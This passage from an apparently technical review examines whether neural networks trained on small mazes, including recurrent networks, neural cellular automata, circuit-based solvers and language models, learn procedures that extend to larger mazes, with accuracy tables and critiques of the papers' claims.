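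The same paper tested whether a pixel's state still matters once its label has settled. With each state frozen at that point, the network solved none of the 9 × 9 mazes. Neighbouring pixels may still have depended on the state's later changes, but a simpler explanation is that freezing a state does not completely fix its label, because the last layers combine neighbouring pixels. The labels of 2.9 per cent of the frozen pixels changed, which is about 17 pixels in the image of a 9 × 9 maze, and one wrong pixel is enough to fail exact match.

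A common stopping rule ends the run when the residual becomes small, but in a two-point cycle the residual always equals the distance between the two states. The rule would never stop DT-Recall on most mazes, even after the network had found the answer. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would solve this for two-point cycles.

### What the cycles mean for the two explanations

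Bansal and colleagues concluded that their network succeeds because its state settles to a fixed point. The measurements contradict this for almost every maze, and Knutson and colleagues found no relation between a network's long-run behaviour and its accuracy.

Path independence is less affected because it allows cycles. Anil and colleagues had already found a maze network with an alignment score of 0.99 that ended in one limit cycle under plain iteration and a different one under Broyden's method. Its accuracy was 99.98 per cent with plain iteration and 99.97 per cent with Broyden's method. Knutson and colleagues followed only one run per maze, so their results cannot show whether DT-Recall reaches the same cycle from other starting states. Bansal and colleagues' damage tests suggest that it at least reaches the same answer, though those tests used only 13 × 13 mazes.

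PI-Net shows the limits of path independence more clearly. A network is path independent if all its runs on a maze end in the same place, even if that place gives the wrong answer. A network that left every maze blank would therefore be path independent. The hypothesis excludes such cases by considering only networks that solve their training mazes, but a network can solve every 9 × 9 maze and still have a wrong fixed point for a much larger one, in which case running it longer won't correct the answer.

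*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* argues that only fixed points make it safe to run a network for any number of iterations. DT-Recall's behaviour suggests this is too strict, since a cycle is just as safe if all its states give the same answer. The paper itself allows for a similar case, in which another iteration changes the state but not the output.

A network can also settle without being a contraction. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, studied versions of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on 1,000 hard sudoku puzzles. They tested 750 states of a version that uses attention, and in each state the next step would stretch differences along at least one direction. In runs that had solved their puzzle, this stretching was typically about 27-fold at step 512. But along the direction the state was moving, the next step typically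 shrank differences to about 0.3 of their size or less. A small disturbance in the most stretched direction died away within 16 steps. Bear and colleagues' inequality would rule out any stretching, so it is stricter than necessary for this network to settle.

### Random starts and noise for fixed-size mazes

Huang and colleagues replaced the single fixed point with the broader idea of an attractor, which is any stable long-run outcome that draws in nearby states, whether a fixed point or a small cycle. A network may have several attractors for the same maze, and some may give wrong answers. Huang and colleagues designed their Equilibrium Reasoners to make the correct attractor easy to reach.

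They began with a small version of TRM and made two changes to its training. The first was to start each run from a random state. The second was to add a little noise ε at every step:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (1 − λ)(f(x, zₖ) − zₖ) + βεₖ.

Here λ = 0.05 makes each step slightly shorter and β = 0.01 sets the amount of noise. The table shows accuracy after 16 steps, the most the network used in training, on 30 × 30 mazes with unique solutions. The last column measures how much the results depend on the starting state, based on 128 random starts, and lower values are better.

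| Training | Accuracy | Path-independence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.9% | 28.60% |
| Random starts | 68.6% | 3.73% |
| Random starts and noise | 82.2% | 1.33% |

Anil and colleagues had isolated the effect of random starts only on prefix sums. Random starts also improved both path independence and accuracy on mazes. The noise raised accuracy by a further 13.6 points but reduced the gap by only 2.4 points, so greater path independence probably does not explain all of its benefit. Huang and colleagues suggest that noise also keeps runs from getting stuck in wrong attractors.

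Running the final network longer, for 64 steps, took four times the computation and raised its accuracy by 6.7 points, to 88.9 per cent. Starting 128 separate runs of 64 steps and keeping the one with the lowest average residual over the last few steps raised accuracy by another 4.1 points, to 93.0 per cent, but took 128 times the computation of a single run.

Choosing the run with the smallest residual does not require the solution, but it can select a wrong answer. If the block is a contraction with constant L near a fixed point z*, then

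‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(x, z) − z‖ / (1 − L).

A small residual therefore shows that the state is near some fixed point, which may be the wrong one. If L is 0.99, the state's distance from the fixed point could also be 100 times the residual. On sudoku, Huang and colleagues found that picking the best-settled run worked well only after they changed the training. In the original network, some runs settled firmly on wrong answers, and a majority vote could do better than picking the best-settled run.

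These gains are on new mazes the same size as the training mazes, not larger ones. Much smaller networks have since beaten 93.0 per cent on the same test mazes. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, even networks with 9,000 weights averaged at least 98.9 per cent, using 64 parallel runs and up to 1,000 steps.

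## What is learned and what is built into the network

Kulvicius and colleagues built breadth-first search into the layers of their network, so it solves mazes without any training. A perfect score on large mazes therefore does not by itself show that a network learned to search, since its designers may have built in most of the method. Several maze networks published in 2026 can solve mazes far larger than those they were trained on, and they differ in how much of the method they learn.

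### Design choices that make maze size irrelevant

Four choices, all made before training, remove most of the differences between a small maze and a large one:

- Each cell receives information only from nearby cells.
- Every cell uses the same weights, so a larger maze needs more copies of the rule but no new weights.
- No cell receives its row or column number.
- Walls block the flow of information, so signals can travel only along corridors.

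DT-Recall has the first three because it consists of convolutional layers. These layers process a wall as just another colour, and information can pass through it. The network has to learn during training to treat walls as barriers.

In the Maryland drawing, leaving aside the start and goal, there are at most 45 ways to arrange walls and open cells around an open cell, whether the maze is 9 × 9 or 201 × 201. A training set of 50,000 small mazes should contain practically every arrangement that the generator can produce, so a local rule has no new arrangements to handle in a larger maze.

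Position codes take new values in larger mazes, because the row and column numbers go beyond those that occurred in training. He and Wu (2027) prove a more general result in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Suppose a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. Then another possible learner behaves identically on all the training inputs but answers differently on some longer one, so the training data cannot determine which of the two is learned. If decisions instead depend only on a finite set of situations, success on inputs up to some finite size guarantees success on every input that fits in the learner's memory.

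The theorem is not about mazes, and it does not strictly cover most maze networks, because it requires a finite set of possible states and their states are real numbers. In Kulvicius and colleagues' network, for example, the numbers in the cells grow with the length of the path, although no cell receives its position. In a large maze, a trained network that stored distances this way would have to handle values that did not occur in training.

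### A neural cellular automaton trained on 9 × 9 mazes

The neural cellular automaton (NCA) that Etcheverry and colleagues developed at Google has all four properties. Its grid has one cell for each drawn cell of the maze, and each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers. In the open cells these numbers start out random. One step of the network works as follows:

1. Four sets of learned 3 × 3 weights combine the cell's state with the states of its eight neighbours.
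2. A small two-layer network, the same for every cell, turns the result into a proposed change, Δx.
3. The cell adds the change to its state x with probability 0.8, and otherwise keeps its old state:

x → x + mΔx, where m is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

The third step leaves a random fifth of the cells unchanged at each update. The updates are therefore asynchronous, and the network cannot rely on all its cells updating at the same time. Two of each cell's 16 numbers give its current label, on or off the route.

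The input encoding makes walls block information. A wall cell's code fixes all 16 of its numbers, so neighbouring cells cannot change it and it cannot pass a signal on. This was a deliberate choice for mazes. In the same team's sudoku networks, the code for a given digit fills only part of the cell's state, and signals can pass through the rest. Diagonal signals cannot cross walls either. In the Maryland drawing, two open cells that touch only at a corner are always next to the same open lattice point, so a diagonal signal between them only cuts a corner.

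Etcheverry and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9, along with their rotations and reflections. They used sample replay, a standard technique for NCAs, in which a buffer holds 256 mazes, each with the network's latest state on it. Each training round draws 64 of them, replaces a quarter of these with fresh starts, and runs all 64 for 100 steps. It then adjusts the weights to improve the labels produced at every step and returns the final states to the buffer. On average, a maze goes through four such runs before a fresh start replaces it, and about 6 per cent of mazes go through more than ten. Training therefore includes some sequences of more than 1,000 steps, though it never traces an error back through more than 100.

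Training also disturbs the states by adding random noise during runs, resetting circular patches of cells to zero, and sometimes replacing the maze with a different one while keeping the old state. Bansal and colleagues had used similar disturbances, but to test DT-Recall after training. Training took about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

The finished network has about 10,000 weights, compared with 784,000 for DT-Recall. The table compares their exact-match accuracy, using the DT-Recall scores from 2022.

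| Maze size | NCA steps | NCA accuracy | DT-Recall iterations | DT-Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 300 | 100.0% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 59 × 59 | 2,000 | 100.0% | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 201 × 201 | 13,000 | 100.0% | 2,000 | 74.0% |

The NCA needs more steps than DT-Recall but far less computation, with about one forty-fourth as many arithmetic operations on a 201 × 201 maze. The comparison is not entirely even, because the NCA receives one symbol per cell while DT-Recall works from coloured pixels. DT-Recall also does better with more iterations than it had here, as Knutson and colleagues found on mazes up to 99 × 99.

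In this design, the number of steps needed depends on the length of the corridors, because signals cannot pass through walls. Each cell updates on four steps in five, so a signal takes about 1.25 steps per cell in a straight corridor. In 13,000 steps it can travel roughly 10,400 cells, about half the longest possible route in a 201 × 201 maze.

The cells' activity first spreads through the open corridors in parallel. Waves then run back from the dead ends and remove the wrong branches until only the route remains. Etcheverry and colleagues describe this as a "seemingly exact" pathfinding algorithm with wavefront expansion and backtracking.

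They also tested a version in which cells that were already confident of their label updated half as often. On 201 × 201 mazes, it needed 29 per cent more steps but 29 per cent fewer cell updates. When they erased patches of the state partway through a run, activity concentrated in the damaged patches and at the end of the unfinished backtracking wave, while finished stretches of the route stayed mostly inactive.

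To find out which parts of the training mattered, they removed some of them and trained each reduced version three times. They conclude from the accuracy curves that the perturbations, combined with sample replay, are critical for generalisation. Asynchronous updates mattered mainly for sudoku. A network with the same cells, neighbourhoods and treatment of walls can therefore do worse on larger mazes if it is trained differently.

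### Solving a maze as an electrical circuit

Oprisa and Toth (2026), in *Metriplector*, built in a physical process instead of a step-by-step update. Their network treats the maze as an electrical circuit and calculates a potential ψ for every cell. At each cell i, the potentials satisfy

Σ wᵢⱼ(ψᵢ − ψⱼ) + λᵢψᵢ = bᵢ,

where the sum runs over the neighbouring cells j. Here wᵢⱼ is how easily current flows between two cells, λᵢ is how much current leaks away at the cell, and bᵢ is the current that enters or leaves there from outside.

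The equation suits a perfect maze. Suppose that current enters at the start, flows only through open cells, and leaves at the goal, with no leaks. No current can flow into a dead end, because it would have no way out, so the potential is constant along each dead end and falls steadily along the route. The equation therefore separates the route from the wrong branches in a maze of any size, before the network has learned anything.

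The network still has to learn which cells are walls. It receives each type of cell as an arbitrary number and learns a small table of conductances between the types. The trained table lets almost no current through walls and lets it flow freely through corridors, so this network learned what the NCA's designers had built in. It also learned to put positive current in at the start and negative current at the goal, and to turn the potentials into labels. F1 measures how well the marked cells match the cells on the route. On 15 × 15 mazes, the trained network scored 1.00 and a baseline with no trained weights scored 0.47.

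The leak gives the equation a unique solution, but it also makes the signal fade with distance. Along a straight corridor with conductance w and a small leak λ, the potential shrinks by a factor of about e (2.72) every √(w/λ) cells. If λ is one hundredth of w, this distance is 10 cells, and only 0.005 per cent of the signal remains after 100 cells. To counter this, Oprisa and Toth divide the leak by the number of cells in the maze. A 39 × 39 maze has 6.76 times as many cells as a 15 × 15 one, so if λ is one hundredth of w in the smaller maze, the distance in the larger one is 26 cells, and about 2 per cent of the signal remains after 100 cells.

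The researchers trained on 250 mazes of size 15 × 15 and tested on 200 of size 39 × 39. With the scaled leak, F1 on the larger mazes ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 across training runs. An earlier version without the scaling scored only 0.43 on the larger mazes. It also scored 1.00 on the 15 × 15 mazes, so results at that size did not show that the scaling was needed. If nothing else changed between the two versions, the success on larger mazes came from the scaling formula, which the researchers supplied.

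These figures are not comparable with the NCA's, because F1 is much more lenient than exact match. A network could average an F1 of 0.95 without getting a single maze completely right.

### A network with the search wave specified in advance

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) left still less to training. The paper proposes a theory of how brains work and includes a maze planner based on it. The planner first activates the goal cell, and activity spreads from there in a wave, reaching each cell one step after it reaches a neighbour. When a cell becomes active, it raises a counter that keeps it from reactivating while the wave passes and then slowly decays. The wave reaches each cell after a number of steps equal to the cell's distance from the goal, so counters nearer the goal have decayed for longer and are lower. The planner then finds a shortest path by walking from the start, always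 moving to the neighbour with the lowest counter.

He and Wu identify the wave as breadth-first search. They used the 1,000 training mazes to fit only two things, which direction to prefer in a tie and whether the wave begins at the goal or the start. The planner then found the shortest path in all 100 perfect mazes tested at each of three sizes, 60 × 60, 120 × 120 and 240 × 240. We would expect this from a correct search procedure, so the result provides almost no evidence about learning.

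The same planner matched the stored route on all 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes, where the trained networks in the paper's comparison scored between 74.5 and 86.73 per cent. A single fitted preference between directions was enough to pick the stored route from the equally short ones.

In a control experiment without the built-in wave, He and Wu's program examined every 3 × 3 window in the training solutions and recorded which arrangements of walls and route cells never occurred. From this it learned that a route never enters a wall, that each cell in the middle of a route has two neighbours on it, and that each end has one. A network that adjusted its answer to obey these rules did not settle on a valid path in any test maze. The rules describe what a route looks like locally but not which way it should go.

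### Longer connections and limited running time

Local rules are slow, so some designs let each cell receive information from further away. Spitznagel and Keuper's adaptive NCA has 256,000 weights, some of which are used to calculate, from the current state, where each cell gets its information next. They trained it on the 30 × 30 mazes of Maze-Hard and then tested it, without further training, on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a different generator. That generator uses a version of Prim's algorithm, which grows a maze by repeatedly opening a random wall at the edge of the part already built.

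| Test mazes | Valid path | Path of optimal length |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-Hard, 30 × 30 | 98.56% | 94.18% |
| Prim, 30 × 30 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Prim, 20 × 20 | 100% | 100% |

The network clearly does not depend on the look of its training mazes. The new mazes were probably easier, which would explain the higher scores. Every Maze-Hard route has at least 110 steps, whereas Prim's algorithm tends to produce short, fairly direct routes. No score is for a maze larger than those in training. The researchers' video includes a 40 × 40 maze, but the paper gives no accuracy at that size and leaves inputs of variable resolution to future work.

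The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) lets every cell receive information from every other cell at each step. Etcheverry and colleagues compared it with one of their NCAs on Maze-Hard, where TRM solved 787 mazes and the NCA solved 790. On the 679 mazes that both solved, TRM settled on the right answer after an average of 3.3 updates of its prediction, and the NCA after 42.3 steps. TRM seemed to jump to the solution, whereas the NCA's answer spread gradually through the maze.

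Solving a maze in three updates saves a lot of computation, but these papers do not show whether the shortcut works at other sizes, because none of them tests TRM on larger mazes. Salvatori and colleagues noted that recursive transformers of this type generally accept only the input size used in training. Other networks with wide connections provide some indirect evidence. The Continuous Thought Machine, which can attend to any part of the image and receives no coordinates, was less accurate on larger mazes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports a steeper fall for T5, a language model trained on mazes with 5 × 5 lattice points. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on new mazes of that size and 9 per cent on 9 × 9 mazes. Both networks differ from TRM in many other ways, so we can't attribute their failures to the wide connections alone.

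Local connections don't guarantee success either. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (2026) describes a network of local agents that repeatedly adjust their answers to agree with their neighbours. After training on 19 × 19 mazes, the network solved nearly all mazes up to 39 × 39, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, which were tested up to 73 × 73. Etcheverry and colleagues call this very limited generalisation, which seems too harsh, because the test allowed only 100 iterations at every size. Their own NCA had 300 steps for a 13 × 13 maze and 2,000 for a 59 × 59 one. The Sheaf-ADMM network may have learned a rule that works on larger mazes but needed more iterations to solve them.

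Salvatori and colleagues allowed their network more steps. It passes messages between neighbouring cells, has no weights that depend on the size of the maze, and was trained on 30 × 30 mazes with unique solutions. With 2,048 steps it solved 81 per cent of 90 × 90 mazes and 47 per cent of 120 × 120 ones. If the error rate per cell had stayed constant, the second score would have been about 69 per cent, so the larger image does not explain the whole fall. The step limit could again be responsible for some of it. A learned stopping rule made the results worse by ending runs too early. It may have learned when mazes of the training size are usually finished, even though the rule for solving them carried over to larger ones.

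### How much credit belongs to training

The case for giving most of the credit to the design is strongest for the NCA, and it goes as follows:

1. A signal can move at most one cell per step, because each cell receives information only from its neighbours.
2. A signal cannot cross a wall, because the states of wall cells never change.
3. Whether a cell is on the route depends on where its corridors eventually lead, which may be thousands of cells away.
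4. Any NCA that labels a large maze correctly must therefore send signals along the corridors, whether from the start and goal or from the dead ends.
5. Every cell follows the same rule, so if the signals behave correctly at each kind of junction in small mazes, they will do so in large ones, given enough steps.

If all five premises hold, any network that solved the mazes had to use some kind of search wave. Perfect accuracy on 201 × 201 mazes then shows that training found a correct local rule, which is a smaller achievement than discovering search.

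Such a rule can also be very simple. Dead-end filling, for example, can start with every open cell marked and repeatedly unmark any cell, other than the start and goal, that has fewer than two marked neighbours above, below, left or right. The NCA's behaviour is more complicated, but the example shows how little a network of this design has to learn.

The first four premises follow from the design and the geometry of the maze, but the design alone does not guarantee the fifth. In a 9 × 9 maze, signals arrive within a few dozen steps. In a 201 × 201 maze, thousands of steps may pass between signals at a junction, and during that time its state must not drift or lose what it has stored. Shared weights do not ensure this stability. Sample replay and perturbations train the network for it, which would explain why the network generalises less well without them.

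Spitznagel and Keuper also tested a second local design that failed. Besides their adaptive network, they trained an ordinary NCA with a 3 × 3 neighbourhood on Maze-Hard. It found a valid path in only 2.54 per cent of the test mazes, and they concluded that purely local perception is insufficient. Etcheverry and colleagues' results contradict this conclusion, since their NCA also has a 3 × 3 neighbourhood and gave valid answers on more than 98 per cent of the same mazes.

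Training probably explains much of the difference. Spitznagel and Keuper trained their network on runs of 18 to 24 steps, and each cell updated with probability 0.5 at each step, so a signal would typically cover only about 12 cells of a route at least 110 steps long. Etcheverry and colleagues used runs of 256 steps on these mazes. Both teams used sample replay, which lets the network continue from where earlier runs ended, but training can correct an early mistake only if its effects appear within the same run. But the networks also differ in design. Spitznagel and Keuper's network receives the walls as an extra input and does not freeze the wall cells, so information can pass through them.

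The design therefore makes success on larger mazes possible, but training determines whether it happens. DT-Recall's 97.3 per cent on 59 × 59 mazes is in one respect better evidence of learning than the NCA's perfect score, because nothing in DT-Recall's design forces signals to follow the corridors. To measure how much the frozen walls contribute, researchers could retrain the maze NCA with the wall code in only part of each cell's state, as in the sudoku networks. Metriplector learned from 250 mazes that walls should block its current, so an NCA might learn this too.

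## Language models given mazes of increasing size

The networks described so far receive a maze as a grid of pixels or cells. A language model instead receives it as text, split into short units called tokens, and writes the route one token at a time. Its design does not encode which cells are neighbours, so it must infer from the text which cells connect.

### Writing a maze as text

The two usual formats are an adjacency list, which lists each open link by the coordinates of the points it joins, and a character grid, which draws the maze with one character per cell. Here is one maze, with 2 × 2 lattice points, in both formats. Coordinates give the row first.

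```
Adjacency list:   (0,1)-(1,1)   (0,0)-(0,1)   (1,0)-(1,1)
                  start (0,0)   goal (1,0)

Character grid:   S..
                  ##.
                  E..
```

The route is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0).

A perfect maze with 5 × 5 lattice points has 24 links to list, and one with 9 × 9 has 80. The links can be listed in any order, so two neighbouring parts of a corridor may be far apart in the text. If the maze is written as a character grid instead, the cell to the right is the next character, but the cell below comes one row later, and row length depends on the size of the maze.

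Some models have trouble counting rows and columns. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for the position of a marked cell in a character grid. It was right 96.7 per cent of the time on 6 × 6 boards and 61.7 per cent on 12 × 12 boards, where the sizes count every cell, including the outer wall. The mark was in a second grid of the same shape, which made the task harder. Still, a model that gets positions wrong this often will have trouble with a large maze before it starts to plan a route.

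In the data sets of *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026), doubling the side of a maze roughly quadruples the length of its text and triples the average route. A maze with 10 × 10 lattice points takes 884 tokens, and one with 20 × 20 takes 3,364. The average route between random start and goal points grows from 26 to 80 moves.

### Four general-purpose models

A 59 × 59 maze was certainly larger than any in DT-Recall's training data, but only the developer of a general-purpose language model could say the same about that model's data. The training text probably includes maze puzzles of many sizes, programs that generate mazes, and explanations of search algorithms. If the model's accuracy falls as mazes grow, the larger mazes are harder for it, but they may not be outside its training data. Neither a fall in accuracy nor a high score on large mazes is therefore enough to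 show whether the model can extrapolate.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, published in April 2026, tested four models from 2025 on mazes with 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 lattice points (9 × 9 to 17 × 17 as drawn), with 50 mazes of each size. The generator used depth-first search and then opened each remaining wall with probability 0.2, which creates loops. A maze with loops can have more than one valid route, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored route exactly.

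Each model received both text formats and several kinds of instruction. The direct instruction was to give only the route, and the step-by-step instruction was to analyse the maze, compare routes and check for walls before answering. The table shows percentage accuracy without worked examples, by number of lattice points.

| Model | Instruction | List, 5 × 5 | List, 7 × 7 | List, 9 × 9 | Grid, 5 × 5 | Grid, 7 × 7 | Grid, 9 × 9 |
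|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 8 | 6 | 2 | 34 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Step by step | 86 | 80 | 42 | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | Direct | 32 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | Step by step | 30 | 24 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Step by step | 78 | 60 | 24 | 26 | 8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Direct | 14 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
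| DeepSeek-Chat | Step by step | 74 | 40 | 24 | 30 | 14 | 10 |

With 50 mazes per score, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 74 to 93 per cent for Gemini's score of 86 per cent and 29 to 56 per cent for its score of 42 per cent, so the fall is too large to be chance. The start and goal were always in opposite corners, so the route took at least 8 moves at 5 × 5 and 16 at 9 × 9. Because path length rose with maze size, the effects of the two on the fall cannot be separated using these scores.

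A maze with 9 × 9 points has 3.24 times as many points as one with 5 × 5. If the chance of a mistake per point stayed constant, Gemini's score would fall from 86 per cent to 0.86^3.24, or 61 per cent. The same calculation gives 45 per cent for Claude and 38 per cent for DeepSeek. All three models scored below these figures. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the models made more mistakes per point in the larger mazes.

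The study attributes the low direct scores to the lack of instructions to reason, but another of its tests makes this doubtful. When asked for the route first and an explanation afterwards, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek still scored 74 to 80 per cent on 5 × 5 adjacency lists. An explanation written after the route cannot improve it, so either these models reasoned before answering anyway or the direct instruction caused some other problem, such as answers in the wrong form. Claude's direct scores on lists are also odd, at zero for every size except 6 × 6, where the score was 28 per cent. Exactly the same happened with three and with five worked examples.

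The character-grid scores need similar caution. With step-by-step instructions, all four models scored between 26 and 34 per cent at 5 × 5 and between 10 and 14 per cent at 9 × 9, although their scores on lists were very different. The study concludes that the models rely on methods tied to one format and lack a general understanding of space. Scores this similar could also come from the way the test drew or marked the grids.

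Other evidence does support the advantage of lists for older models. *Lost in Aggregation* (June 2026) compared formats on small perfect mazes using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. Average success was 34 per cent with a list of open cells, 27 per cent with a description in words, 15 per cent with a character grid and 7 per cent with a picture.

### Separating difficulty from extrapolation

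An appendix to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* reports an experiment that, unlike the paper's main one, controlled which mazes the model trained on. The researchers took T5, which had already learned from ordinary text, and trained five copies, each on 8,000 mazes of a single size. They then tested every copy on all five sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct routes, with maze size again measured in lattice points.

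| Training size | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 7 × 7 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 80.6 | 40.7 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 6 × 6 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 44.9 | 25.8 | 16.8 |
| 7 × 7 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| 8 × 8 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 37.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 53.7 |

On the diagonal, where the training and test sizes match, accuracy still falls from 80.6 to 53.7 per cent as the mazes get larger. This loss of 27 points does not involve extrapolation. The copy trained on 5 × 5 mazes scores only 9.3 per cent at 9 × 9, another 44 points lower, because it never trained on that size. For a general-purpose model there is only one curve, which may combine both effects in unknown proportions.

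Scores fell almost only when a copy was tested on mazes larger than those it was trained on. The copy trained on 9 × 9 mazes did nearly as well on 5 × 5 mazes as the copy trained on that size. On mazes just one size larger than its training mazes, a copy scored 16 to 36 points lower than the copy trained on the larger size.

Small transformers trained from scratch on text show a similar weakness in a simpler task, predicting the result of moves in a maze rather than finding a route. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), going from 3 × 3 mazes to 4 × 4 and 4 × 5 ones required several times more training data, although the rules of movement were identical, and examples from mazes of other sizes helped only modestly. A convolutional network applies the same local rule to every part of a larger grid, but this transformer apparently had to learn to do much of that from examples.

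### Errors along a longer route

*Lost in Aggregation* looked for the point at which longer routes go wrong. Its perfect mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30 lattice points, again with the start and goal in opposite corners. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three models, solved 96 per cent of the smallest mazes, 6 per cent at 10 × 10 and none of the larger ones. Difficulty at a given size had little effect on success. At 5 × 5, the model solved 30 to 32 per cent of the mazes in each of the easy, medium and hard groups, although the groups differed greatly in how many junctions and dead ends they had.

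The models could list the open cells in a given row 92 to 100 per cent of the time at every maze size, so unreadable input can't explain the collapse. They were much less reliable at junctions, choosing the correct branch only 48 per cent of the time when asked about a single junction in a 10 × 10 maze. A route at that size passes about 5.5 junctions. If each choice is independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.48^5.5, or about 2 per cent, which matches the average success rate the study observed.

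The models were even less accurate at junctions when writing out a whole route, scoring 30 per cent at 10 × 10 and 12 per cent at 30 × 30, compared with 48 and 40 per cent on single questions. According to the study, the gap is evidence that combining decisions over a long plan adds difficulty of its own. Earlier mistakes may explain some of the gap, since a model that has already jumped to a cell it could not reach is less likely to choose the next branch correctly.

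Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, propose that the growing text itself causes errors. They prove, under a set of assumptions, that the chance of a wrong next step approaches that of a random guess as irrelevant text accumulates, but stays constant if the model receives only the relevant text each time. Their system therefore gives a small transformer one short instruction at a time and keeps the rest in an external stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. With this setup, the transformer could carry out depth-first search in perfect mazes. The test mazes were new but the same sizes as those used in training, so the results do not show whether the method extrapolates to larger ones.

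The older models, too, did better when an ordinary program did part of the work. In *Lost in Aggregation*, a program followed the corridors and backed out of dead ends, while GPT-4o was told when it was at a junction and chose which branch to take. Success on 15 × 15 mazes rose from 0 to 70 per cent, but it fell back to near zero on 30 × 30 mazes.

### Does longer reasoning mean a harder maze?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *From Pixels to BFS* found that models given maze images convert the picture into a text grid and then try paths one after another in words, which can take thousands of tokens. The length of this text is not necessarily a reliable measure of how hard the maze is.

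In September 2025, Palod and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with about 380 million weights. They controlled all of its maze training, starting from random weights and using only 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. Each training example contained the maze, a full record of an A* search and the route. The record has one entry for each cell the search discovers and another for each cell it examines. Its length therefore matches their measure of difficulty, and they could compare that length with the length of the record the model produced.

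Longer searches tended to go with longer written records on new mazes from Wilson's algorithm, but this relation disappeared on grids with randomly placed walls. The clearest failures were on grids with no inner walls. In one example, the goal is four moves from the start, and the correct record has 25 entries, or about 125 tokens. On some of the easiest of these grids, the model wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid route.

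Palod and colleagues conclude that the length depends on how close a maze is to the training data and not on its difficulty. Their scatter plots support the claim about difficulty better than the claim about training data, because the length could stop tracking difficulty without being determined by unfamiliarity. Size did not affect the result, since every grid was 30 × 30. But because they knew the training data, they could attribute the failure to a new kind of maze. This is impossible for the four general-purpose models above.

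### Scores from late 2026

Most of the scores above for general-purpose models are now out of date. As early as July 2025, *MazeEval* found that one model, OpenAI's o3, solved every maze from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, though with only five mazes per size. Most of the other models' scores dropped sharply beyond 7 × 7.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 mazes with randomly placed walls. The mazes were 6 × 6, 8 × 8 and 10 × 10, including the outer wall. Each size had equal numbers of short, medium and long routes, which ranged from 2 to 17 moves across the three sizes. Any route to the exit counted if it took no more than three times the minimum number of moves.

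| Model | Character grid, whole route at once | Image, whole route at once | Character grid, up to three moves at a time | Image, up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 82.2% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.7% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

At this size, presenting a maze as a character grid or an image no longer causes these models serious difficulty. The mazes are too small to show where accuracy begins to fall, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the 30 × 30 mazes that the 2024 models failed to solve.

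They also gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 150 mazes from the maze-dataset library, all of one size, which shows the effect of path length alone. When the mazes were given as text, the model solved 73 per cent of those with routes of up to 8 moves, 53 per cent with 10 to 16 moves and 65 per cent with 18 or more, so success did not decline steadily. When they were given as images, it solved 22 per cent of the shortest group and none of the others. The researchers then trained only the vision part of the model to read boards, without showing it any mazes or routes. Its overall success from images rose from 10.7 to 64.0 per cent, almost equal to its 64.7 per cent from text. This suggests that much of its apparent difficulty with planning came from misreading the images, although it still solved only 17 per cent of the mazes with the longest routes from images.

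*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), also from November, reports much lower scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of its 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, on grids from 8 × 8 to 14 × 14. The models received only images of the maze as it changed and a list of past events, and had to discover what keys, doors and switches do. Path length explained 2 per cent or less of the variation in their progress, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for three earlier models. Both newer models could complete routes of more than 75 actions on the largest grids, but neither solved any of the 35 mazes that had a switch.

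## Whether solving larger mazes shows that an algorithm was learned

Bansal and colleagues describe their maze solver as a network that "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm". The reasoning behind this description, which runs through the Maryland papers of 2021 and 2022, has three steps:

1. After training on small mazes, the network solves much larger ones.
2. A network that had only memorised answers to small mazes could not do this.
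3. The network has therefore learned a procedure that works at any size.

The first premise is well supported, since DT-Recall, the 2022 network, solved every maze up to 99 × 99 when Knutson and colleagues tested it. The second is hard to dispute, because no list of answers to 9 × 9 mazes contains the answer to a 99 × 99 one. But the conclusion does not follow, because a network could do something other than memorise answers or learn a general procedure. It could follow a rule that works only on mazes with some feature that all the training mazes share. If the larger test mazes come from the same generator, they share that feature too, and the rule will work on them at every size.

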